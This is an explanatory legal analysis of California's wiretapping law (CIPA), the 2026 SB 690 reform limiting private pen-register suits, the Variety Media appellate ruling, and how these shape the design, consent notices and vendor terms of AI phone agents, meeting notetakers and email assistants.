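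The Alliance described a solo lawyer in Los Angeles who targeted about 40 plumbing and air-conditioning companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, and neither lawyer was a customer of the companies. Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family installs solar panels, told CalMatters that she learned from her mail in May that someone was suing the business for over $35,000. That amount equals the statutory damages for about seven violations.

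### The 2025 version and what it would have meant for AI

Senator Anna Caballero introduced SB 690 in February 2025 as a bill about the Peace Officers Memorial. A month later, according to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB690* (2025), she replaced the text with amendments to CIPA sections 631, 632, 632.7, 637.2 and 638.50. The new text exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's rules on wiretapping, eavesdropping, recording and pen registers. The exemption applied to criminal liability as well as private suits.

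The bill took its definition of a business purpose from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The purposes listed in the CCPA include customer service, analytics, internal research for technological development, and work to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" a company's own service. The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which the company collected the information, or to a compatible purpose.

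That list describes much of what AI vendors do with conversations. ConverseNow could have argued that taking Eliza Taylor's pizza order was customer service and that learning from the call improved its own product. Otter could have said the same about training on meetings. Courts would then have had to decide whether training was proportionate, and the dispute between the extension test and the capability test would have mattered much less. The change would not have affected federal claims.

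The Senate passed this version 35–0, but it stalled in the Assembly in 2025. Jones Day attributes the delay to objections from labor leaders and advocates for victims of domestic violence. The digital rights group EFF nicknamed it the "Corporate Cover-Up Act". A coalition of opponents warned that companies could spy on people simply to "train AI" with the information.

In July 2026 the committee concluded that the exemption was broader than its supporters seemed to intend. Because it was not limited to websites, it could have exempted secret recordings of any confidential conversation that a company had a commercial reason to record. Caballero agreed to drop the exemption and limit the bill to pen registers.

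### What the governor signed

The final version passed the legislature on August 28, 2026, without a dissenting vote in either chamber, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. It amends only section 637.2, which lets injured people sue. From January 1, 2027, only the state's attorney general may sue a private business under section 638.51 over conduct on a website, online application or mobile application.

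The conduct itself remains illegal, as WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) stresses. The restriction also does not cover telephone calls, so in theory a plaintiff could still use section 638.51 against a vendor whose phone software logs callers' numbers. The vendor could answer that whoever receives a call is entitled to know where it came from. One federal court has said something similar about people who record the IP addresses of messages they receive.

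Summaries of the law differ on which pending cases it covers. Shumaker's *California SB 690* (2026) quotes the final text, which extends the change to pending claims if the plaintiff's "action commenced within two years" before the law takes effect. The change therefore covers pending suits filed on or after January 1, 2025. CDF Labor Law's *Trapped and Traced No More* (2026) instead describes the change as applying to claims that "accrued" in the past two years, which normally refers to the date of the violation. For example, the final text ends a pending claim filed in March 2025 over a website visit in November 2024, but CDF's wording suggests that the claim would survive.

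The retroactive rule doesn't cover suits filed before 2025, such as *Shah*. It also doesn't cover cases that have reached final judgment, according to the committee, and claims under other statutes can continue even in the same complaint. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the rule applies to filed litigation and not demand letters. This makes little practical difference, because someone who has only sent a letter won't be able to file a covered suit once the law takes effect.

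Plaintiffs may challenge the retroactive rule because it takes away claims they had already filed. Legislators anticipated this and added a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

### Variety Media v. Superior Court

One week before the bill passed, an appellate court addressed what section 638.51 prohibits. A visitor to the website of *Variety*, an entertainment magazine, alleged that trackers sent his IP address and device details to data brokers, who built profiles of visitors to sell to advertisers. The trial judge let the suit proceed, and *Variety* asked the appellate court to intervene.

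In *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, a tentative ruling dated August 21, 2026, the state's Court of Appeal rejected Variety's main argument, that the section covers only telephones. The judges reasoned that the legislature had modeled the definition on federal law, which already covered the internet, so that California police could comply with federal rules while meeting the state constitution's stricter standard. A definition limited to telephones would have left police exposed to federal liability when they monitored internet traffic.

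Variety still won on a narrower point. A pen register traditionally records whom a person is calling. The judges concluded that the statute covers only data likely to identify the destination of a communication, and a visitor's IP address identifies the source. The plaintiff had also submitted screenshots in which the trackers recorded the name of Variety's site, which is a destination. But it was unclear whether the trackers captured the name during the visit or sent a separate message about it afterwards. The judges would let the plaintiff amend his complaint because Variety had raised the point only in its reply brief.

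This distinction would defeat many complaints that rely on an IP address alone. It also gives plaintiffs a reason to relabel the tracker as a trap and trace device, since that definition covers information about a communication's source. SB 690 prevents most private plaintiffs from suing on either theory, so the distinction will matter mainly to the attorney general and to people who sued before 2025.

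Other parts of the ruling could matter more to AI companies. Businesses often argue that the CCPA, which lets people opt out of certain uses of their data, should govern online activity instead of CIPA. The judges found no irreconcilable conflict between the two laws, because the CCPA requires businesses to inform consumers when collecting their data but doesn't make that notice sufficient to permit the collection. That reasoning would apply equally to section 631. The judges also declined to apply the rule of lenity, which Judge Chhabria had used to narrow section 631 in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*. The two decisions are compatible because they interpret different words, and the judges in *Variety* could rely on decades of federal decisions about the same definition.

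The ruling was tentative. The court heard argument on August 25, and its opinion was due within 90 days of the case's submission, according to Fenwick. A similar case involving Reuters went to another division of the state's appellate courts, according to ZwillGen, a law firm that filed a brief in the *Variety* case.

### Who needed the change

Caballero said her bill would stop "abusive shake down lawsuits" against small businesses and nonprofits that could afford to settle but not to fight. The committee largely accepted this argument for pen register claims, which it thought mostly concerned the harmless, ordinary operation of websites, but not for claims under sections 631 and 632, where many cases involved highly offensive intrusions. This distinction is sensible because a bakery whose website discloses an IP address has done little harm, while a company that collects what people type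 about their health may have done a lot, and the 2025 version of the bill would have treated both alike.

The Alliance also argued that the CCPA already protects consumers. It said the legislature had deliberately chosen a right to opt out, because people who must consent on every website just click "I agree". Opponents replied that opting out works poorly against companies whose presence is hidden. An analysis for the Assembly's Public Safety Committee noted that a website must say it shares data for "marketing" or "analytics" but need not name the companies that receive it. The CCPA also does not let individuals sue over routine tracking.

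Enforcement now depends on the attorney general. The Alliance told the committee that the attorney general had never enforced CIPA against online activity, and offered this as a sign that the law was never meant to apply there. Critics could take the same fact as a reason to expect no enforcement at all. However, Fenwick notes that the attorney general has brought cases over tracking technology under the CCPA, so websites still face some supervision.

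Other critics say large technology companies gained most. CalMatters reports that Meta, Amazon, Google and X backed the bill. The Alliance's founder, Andrew Kingman, is also general counsel of an industry coalition that some of the same companies support, and the Alliance spent over $234,000 on the bill in two quarters of 2026. It searched court records to find small-business owners who had been sued, then recruited them to testify. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports said big companies use smaller organizations "as the mouthpiece" because their own brands may be too toxic. Kingman declined to comment on the record about this.

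The bill's text is better evidence of who benefited than the lobbying, which shows who wanted it. Large companies face more of these claims and save more money when the claims disappear, but they lost the part of the bill that would have helped them most. In the case over the period-tracking app Flo, the jury found Meta liable under section 632, and a judge has signaled that the company may face damages of up to $8 billion. The 2025 version of the bill would have exempted commercial purposes from that section, and Spencer Fane says earlier drafts would have applied to cases pending on January 1, 2026. The final law does not change section 632, and groups including UltraViolet and the Tech Oversight Project dropped their opposition after the revision.

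Hayley Tsukayama of EFF was more worried about what would come next, and Kingman told CalMatters that his coalition intends to seek changes to the wiretapping provisions too.

### What remains for AI products

Sections 631, 632 and 632.7 are unchanged, and almost every suit over AI phone agents, notetakers and chat windows relies on at least one of them. A pen register by definition does not record contents, so section 638.51 was never well suited to claims against software that works by understanding what people say. In May 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed a pen register claim that Meta had secretly linked Android users' browsing to their accounts, because browsing data is not routing information. She let the wiretapping and eavesdropping claims proceed, the Daily Journal reports.

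The reform may even lead to more suits against AI vendors. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) report in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* that plaintiffs' firms are already moving to section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act in demand letters and new complaints. They also expect plaintiffs to convert pending pen register claims into wiretap claims. Wiretap claims are harder to plead because they require the contents of a communication, and an IP address is not contents. But contents are easier to find in a chatbot's transcripts than in an online shop's visitor statistics, and Fenwick lists chatbots and chat widgets among the continuing targets. Pan and colleagues expect plaintiffs to bring many of the new claims in arbitration, where defendants have fewer ways to seek penalties for baseless filings.

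The legislature may revisit CIPA. In his signing letter, which WilmerHale quotes, Newsom wrote that CIPA contains other old statutes "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants". Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reports that he urged lawmakers to extend the ban on private suits to more claims over website tracking. If they revive an exemption for commercial purposes to do this, it could again cover AI vendors that train on people's conversations. An exemption limited to website trackers would not change the law for phone agents and meeting notetakers.

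## How the rulings affect the design of AI assistants in 2026

California's 2026 reform left sections 631, 632 and 632.7 in place, so companies that build or buy AI assistants still have to account for them in their designs. Judges who let claims proceed often relied on a choice the company had made, such as a term that let it train on calls. A different choice would have left the plaintiff with less to allege.

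| Design choice | Legal element it affects | What tends to help the company | Where the point arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Whether a third party hears the conversation at all | The deployer runs the model on machines that the vendor cannot reach | *Rogers*, on taping one's own call |
| Who may use the conversation, and for what | Extension and capability tests; crime-tort exception | The contract forbids the vendor's own use and the system prevents it | *Graham*, *Javier*, *Ambriz*, the Otter ruling |
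| Whether software analyzes speech live or afterwards | "In transit" in the reading clause | Analysis starts after the conversation ends | *Torres* |
| What the company keeps | Recording under sections 632 and 632.7; capability test | The company deletes audio and text early but keeps proof of consent | *Torres*, *Saucedo* |
| Who is told, and when | Consent; confidentiality under section 632 | Everyone gets a notice before capture begins | *Javier*, *Busby* |
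| Who can refuse | Consent | Anyone present can stop the tool and still take part | The Otter complaints |
| Which outside code or reviewers see the conversation | Third parties; aiding clause | No advertising trackers, and staff need the deployer's approval to look | *Torres*, the ChatGPT and Perplexity suits |

Analyzing a call only after it ends reduces a vendor's exposure under the reading clause but increases it under the sections on recording, because the vendor has to store the conversation until the software analyzes it. Judge Breyer ruled for the defendants in *Torres* because nobody had read the communications in transit. Fisher Phillips' *California Court Rejects Attempt to Expand Third-Party Eavesdropping Claims to Internet Communications* calls his order the first merits ruling in the recent wave of suits over website cookies. A monthly report on customer complaints can wait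 until calls are over, but an ordering agent has to understand the caller during the call.

Keeping less data also limits what opponents in unrelated lawsuits can demand. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) notes that AI transcripts preserve jokes and quickly corrected remarks that a person taking minutes would leave out. Deleting a conversation does little once a vendor has trained a model on it. Since Granola admits that it cannot extract such data, Barnes & Thornburg suggest that a customer's contractual right to deletion may be unenforceable in practice with some vendors. A customer who objects to training therefore has to turn it off before the first meeting.

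The deployer's own settings can also become evidence. A claim against Kroger failed because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that the company knew, or should have known, what its chat vendor was doing, according to National Law Review. A restaurant that ticked a box allowing its vendor to train on calls would struggle to make the same argument. Farley and Saladrigas write that plaintiffs' lawyers search vendors' marketing for statements about training and treat published customer lists as a "short list" of future defendants.

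### One restaurant, three phone agents

Suppose that a customer in California calls a local restaurant from her mobile phone. An AI agent answers, takes her order, address and card number, and saves a recording. Nobody tells her about the recording or about any outside company. The restaurant could have set up this agent in three ways:

- It hires a vendor whose terms allow training on calls, and the vendor does train on them.
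- It hires a vendor that runs the agent but cannot use the calls for itself, because the contract forbids it and technical controls prevent it.
- It runs the model on its own servers, and the company that wrote the software receives nothing.

In the table, "settled" means a statute or binding decision resolves the question, "likely" means existing rulings support the answer, and "guess" means they leave the question open. It is unsettled which of the two tests California's courts should use.

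| | Vendor trains on calls | Vendor cannot use calls for itself | Restaurant runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension test | Vendor is a third party (likely) | Vendor is the restaurant's tool (likely) | No third party (likely) |
| Capability test | Vendor is a third party (likely) | Vendor is the restaurant's tool (guess) | No third party (likely) |
| Section 632.7 | Even a participant needs consent to record (settled); an AI server counts as a telephone (guess) | Same | Same, and the restaurant is the one recording |
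| Wiretap Act | No liability, unless the training is itself a crime or tort (guess) | No liability (likely) | No liability, because the restaurant is a party (likely) |

A vendor that trains on calls is in much the same position as ConverseNow in *Taylor*. If the terms required the restaurant's permission and the restaurant refused, the two tests could lead to different results, a problem that also came up in *Ambriz*. Broad terms make the vendor's position worse. The order in *Tate v. VITAS* describes terms that let Invoca use data "to optimize and improve Services or otherwise operate Invoca's business", and the last phrase would cover almost any use.

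The arrangement that bars the vendor from using calls is the hardest to assess. The law firm Pearl Cohen reads *Ambriz* as a warning that a vendor with the technical ability to exploit calls may be liable even if a contract restricts it. That reading goes beyond the facts, because Google's terms allowed training if the customer agreed. *Torres* supports the warning better, since Breyer gave little weight to a license agreement when the vendor's staff could open recordings anyway. *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* (Loring and Ramsden, 2026) says more cautiously that contractual limits may not be decisive, and advises restaurants to check that the vendor's promises match its access controls, retention settings and separation of customers' data.

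Real technical controls would have to do more than switch off a training feature. The vendor's servers could erase the live audio when the order is complete and encrypt the saved recording with a key that only the restaurant holds. The Salesforce case gives some support for treating such a vendor as a tool. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in *Taylor* that the judge in that case used the capability test but still dismissed the first complaint, because it did not show that Salesforce could use chats for "any other purpose than furnishing them to Kaiser", its client.

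Even with strict controls, the model has to process the caller's words unencrypted to respond, and the vendor, which wrote the software, could later change it to keep a copy. If that possibility were enough to fail the capability test, no outside vendor could pass, and the test would treat every separate company as a third party. Judge Illston found that approach less helpful in *Taylor*. Courts would more sensibly consider what the vendor could do with the system as it ran during the call, but none seems to have decided this for a system with such strict controls.

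Running the model in-house removes the outside listener, provided the software really sends nothing back. Error reports that include snippets of speech would revive the dispute, and so might rented servers whose owner can read what is on them. The restaurant still cannot record in secret, because section 632.7 binds participants. If it recorded 40 mobile calls a day for a year without consent, and a court counted each as one violation, the statutory damages would be:

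40 × 365 × $5,000 = $73,000,000

With a one-sentence notice at the start of the call, the restaurant would not need to argue that its server is not a telephone or, if it saves only a transcript, that text is not a recording. Neither argument is reliable enough to build a product on.

The restaurant agreed to the arrangement, which counts as consent under the Wiretap Act if the restaurant was a party to the call. It shouldn't help the customer much to argue that the restaurant was not a party because its staff were never on the line. If the restaurant was not the party she spoke to, the vendor presumably was, although Cahoy (2026) notes that the judge in *Lisota* thought identifying the parties could be complex when a call passes through several companies. Her better argument is that the vendor recorded her to train on the call unlawfully, a theory that Judge Lee found plausible in the Otter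 case. The ordinary-course exception may not help a vendor that only answers calls, because such a vendor might not count as a communications provider.

The customer may also have to sue in state court. In *Lien v. Talkdesk*, a federal judge found recorded calls with clothing retailers "simply not private or personal enough" for standing, according to a post reproduced on a privacy blog (Dissent, 2025, *Recording of Customer Service Call "Not Private or Personal Enough"*). Her card number gives her a better argument than someone who asked about a sweater, but a caller who paid cash at the counter might have no federal case.

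### What a notice has to say

The announcement "This call may be recorded" does not tell callers that another company is listening, or what it will do with their words. Invoca remained a defendant in *Busby* despite similar announcements, and Farley and Saladrigas expect courts to examine whether companies disclosed a vendor's live analysis as well as the recording.

The short notice still has some legal value because California recognizes implied consent. Paul Hastings cites *Rojas v. HSBC* (2023), in which an appellate court found that a plaintiff had consented to call recording even though she never expressly agreed. A restaurant that records its own calls could probably rely on the usual announcement. The announcement offers the least protection when an outside company also uses the call for its own purposes.

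For the restaurant whose vendor trains on calls, a fuller notice might read:

> Thanks for calling Rosa's. You are speaking with an AI system from Ordervox, a separate company. Ordervox records and transcribes this call to take your order and to train the software it sells to other restaurants. To order from a person, with no AI and no recording, press 2 now.

Both names are invented, and no court has approved this wording. The notice identifies the listener, which addresses the complaint that callers thought they were speaking only to the restaurant. It also separates taking the order from training, so a caller cannot reasonably assume that training is part of taking the order. The option to press 2 makes staying on the line better evidence of agreement, but the restaurant must make sure that pressing it stops the software, because if the AI keeps transcribing, the notice is proof that the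 restaurant made a false promise.

If the vendor cannot use the calls for its own purposes, the restaurant could replace the clause about training with "and does not use it for anything else". If the restaurant runs its own model, it can leave out the vendor but should still mention the recording.

The agent has to give the notice before it asks for the order, because *Javier* requires prior consent. This is easier by phone than in a meeting, because an agent controls the opening seconds of a call, while people who join a meeting late may miss both a spoken announcement and an earlier chat message. Morrison Foerster suggests a pop-up or banner before recording begins, a link to a policy that covers training, and a control that lets any participant pause or remove the notetaker. An email after the meeting is too late to obtain consent, but it may help someone ask for deletion.

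O'Connell would have financial advisers read a standard statement that names the tool and gives clients a real chance to decline. This is a sound practice, but it fails whenever an adviser forgets. ZwillGen proposes that a vendor whose product depends on other people's consent should either obtain that consent itself or build the product so that nobody can use it without consent. A vendor can do this easily, for example by making the notetaker wait until each person has clicked on a consent banner.

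It is not publicly known how many orders restaurants lose, or how many callers hang up, because of such notices. The sample above has 54 words, so it takes about 22 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute, compared with two seconds for "this call may be recorded". That is a long time for someone ordering a pizza, and a restaurant would want to shorten it. The easiest way to shorten the notice honestly is to stop the vendor from training on its calls, since the restaurant then has less to explain.

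Indirect evidence suggests that visible AI tools meet resistance. PYMNTS cites a *New York Times* report that corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start. However, the lawyers were worried about creating evidence for lawsuits, so this doesn't show how ordinary participants react to a privacy notice. The same article cites a 2025 survey by Fellow.ai, which sells a notetaker, in which three in four professionals used an AI notetaker at work. Granola advertises that nobody will notice its software, which suggests that the company sees a commercial advantage in being invisible but doesn't measure that advantage.

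### What vendors' terms allow

Much of what is publicly known about vendors' terms in these disputes comes from complaints, court orders and law firms' summaries, and vendors can change their terms at any time. The terms differ mainly in whether customers must act to prevent training. Google needs its business customer's agreement before it uses calls for its own purposes, while Granola's users on the Free and Business plans have to opt out. Retention terms also differ. Granola says it saves no audio, and Otter sets no fixed date for deleting personal information.

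Otter and Granola also leave most of the work of obtaining consent to their customers. Otter's bot is visible, but according to Morrison Foerster, the plaintiffs allege that it showed participants no notice and no link to a policy disclosing the training. Granola's notices are optional, and Barnes & Thornburg quote the company as saying that it "does not configure these settings on behalf of customers" and that customers "remain responsible for determining what notice or consent is required". Such terms may help a vendor recover money from a customer who broke them, but not defend itself against claims by other people in the meeting.

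There is little sign that the lawsuits have changed these defaults. Barnes & Thornburg described Granola's default as still in place 13 days after Tarra Chamberlain sued, though that is a short time to redesign a product. Bleicher and Landis described the same default in October, but they were summarizing her complaint. Companies may be more likely to change a product as part of a settlement, as Google and Yahoo did in the suits over email scanning.

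A vendor can also be sued for changing a default in its own favor. According to Farley and Saladrigas, customers in *Khan v. Figma* allege that the design tool company changed its terms and then opted them into "Content Training". The claims rest on contract and privacy theories, so Figma could win an argument about who is an eavesdropper and still face them. ZwillGen makes a similar point about the unfair business practice claims against Otter, which depend on what a reasonable person would expect. A vendor with a good technical defense to wiretapping still has to make its marketing match what its software does.

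### Assistants that read a user's incoming messages

An AI assistant constantly handles messages written by people other than its user. The user can consent to the assistant reading their mail, but can't consent on behalf of the senders. Whether the law requires the senders' consent depends largely on when the assistant reads the messages.

Suppose Ana emails Ben about her illness, and Ben uses an assistant from an outside company. If the assistant logs in to Ben's mailbox an hour later and summarizes the message, it is reading stored mail, which is not an interception under *Konop*. A court would probably also conclude that the message was no longer in transit under section 631. The federal Stored Communications Act lets a user of an email service authorize access to messages intended for that user, so Ben's permission should be enough. This also matches ordinary expectations, because Ben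 could have shown the email to a friend.

If the assistant analyzes Ana's message to Ben while it is still in transit, Ben's consent is generally enough under federal law. California also requires Ana's consent if the company behind the assistant is a third party under whichever test the court uses. The claims of people without Yahoo accounts survived on this ground in 2014.

Notifying senders cannot solve this problem for email. Ana doesn't know what software Ben uses when she presses send, and an automatic reply that mentions the assistant would reach her only after the assistant had received her first message. The safer design is to read mail only after delivery and never train on what senders wrote. The ban on training protects Ana more than waiting for delivery does.

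Ana would also find it hard to sue. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the judge in *Thele v. Google* dismissed the Gmail users' complaint for lack of specifics. Any evidence that the assistant summarized Ana's email would be on Ben's screen.

Voice assistants cannot wait for a message to be delivered before processing it. If Ben's assistant answers his phone, it must interpret Ana's speech as she talks, and section 632.7 may apply if it records her. But it can tell her what it is before she says anything, and she can hang up. Wearable recorders are harder to reconcile with California law. Clifford Chance warns employers about AI notetaking devices in the form of tie clips and credit cards, and people in the room cannot object to a device they don't recognize as a microphone. Section 632 would require everyone in a confidential conversation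 to consent to being recorded, so a designer should at least add a visible light or a spoken announcement.

An assistant that attends a meeting in its user's place may lack valid consent even under federal law, which requires consent from only one party to the conversation. Otter's bot allegedly joins meetings that the account holder has declined, and someone who is absent from a meeting is hard to describe as a party to it. Unless another participant agrees to the bot, there may be no valid consent. Courts do not seem to have ruled on this point, but a vendor could avoid the problem by having the bot leave whenever its user is absent or by asking the people present for consent.

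### Access to check for misuse

A vendor that cannot see its customers' conversations has a better defense to wiretap claims, but it will struggle to notice when a customer uses its phone agent to run a scam. The usual legal advice favors less access. Morrison Foerster recommends that businesses let a notetaker vendor use recordings "solely to provide the notetaking service". Under a strict reading, the vendor could not open a transcript to investigate a report of covert recording. Loring and Ramsden tell restaurants to find out whether human review is switched on, but they don't address whether a vendor might need it for safety.

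Under the extension test, a court would have to decide whether checking for misuse is part of the service or serves the vendor's own purposes. It arguably does both, since customers benefit from a product that criminals avoid and the vendor protects its reputation. In *Taylor*, Judge Illston cited an earlier ruling in favor of a vendor that allegedly did nothing with the data "other than to store it", and a vendor that scans every call for fraud does considerably more. But fraud detection lacks the feature that made training so damaging in the Otter case, because it does not turn callers' words into material for a new product.

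The capability test makes the conflict worse, because a reviewer who can open a call to look for a scam can also open it for other reasons. In *Torres*, even access limited to customers' requests for help counted against ActiveProspect.

The federal "necessary incident" rule lets communications providers conduct some investigations. The same provision forbids providers of voice service to the public from random monitoring, except for mechanical or service quality checks. Investigating a complaint therefore seems safer than listening to a random sample of calls. Section 631 has no comparable exception for most AI vendors.

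One compromise is to run an automatic check inside the customer's locked system and send the vendor only an alert. An alert reveals far less than a transcript, but one such as "probable bank fraud" still conveys something about what the call meant, so a plaintiff could argue that it discloses contents. The vendor could also let the customer hold the key and approve each inspection. This arrangement has some support because Breyer distinguished an earlier case in which only the account holder could grant access.

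A customer who is running a scam will refuse. The vendor can then suspend the account without access to anyone's conversation, but it would have to act on complaints and calling patterns without hearing the calls. It would also need the customer to keep recordings until victims come forward, which may take weeks. Early deletion, which helps against a wiretap claim, would destroy those recordings. For an honest restaurant, adding "and checks calls for fraud" to the opening notice would solve much of the problem and make the notice about two seconds longer.
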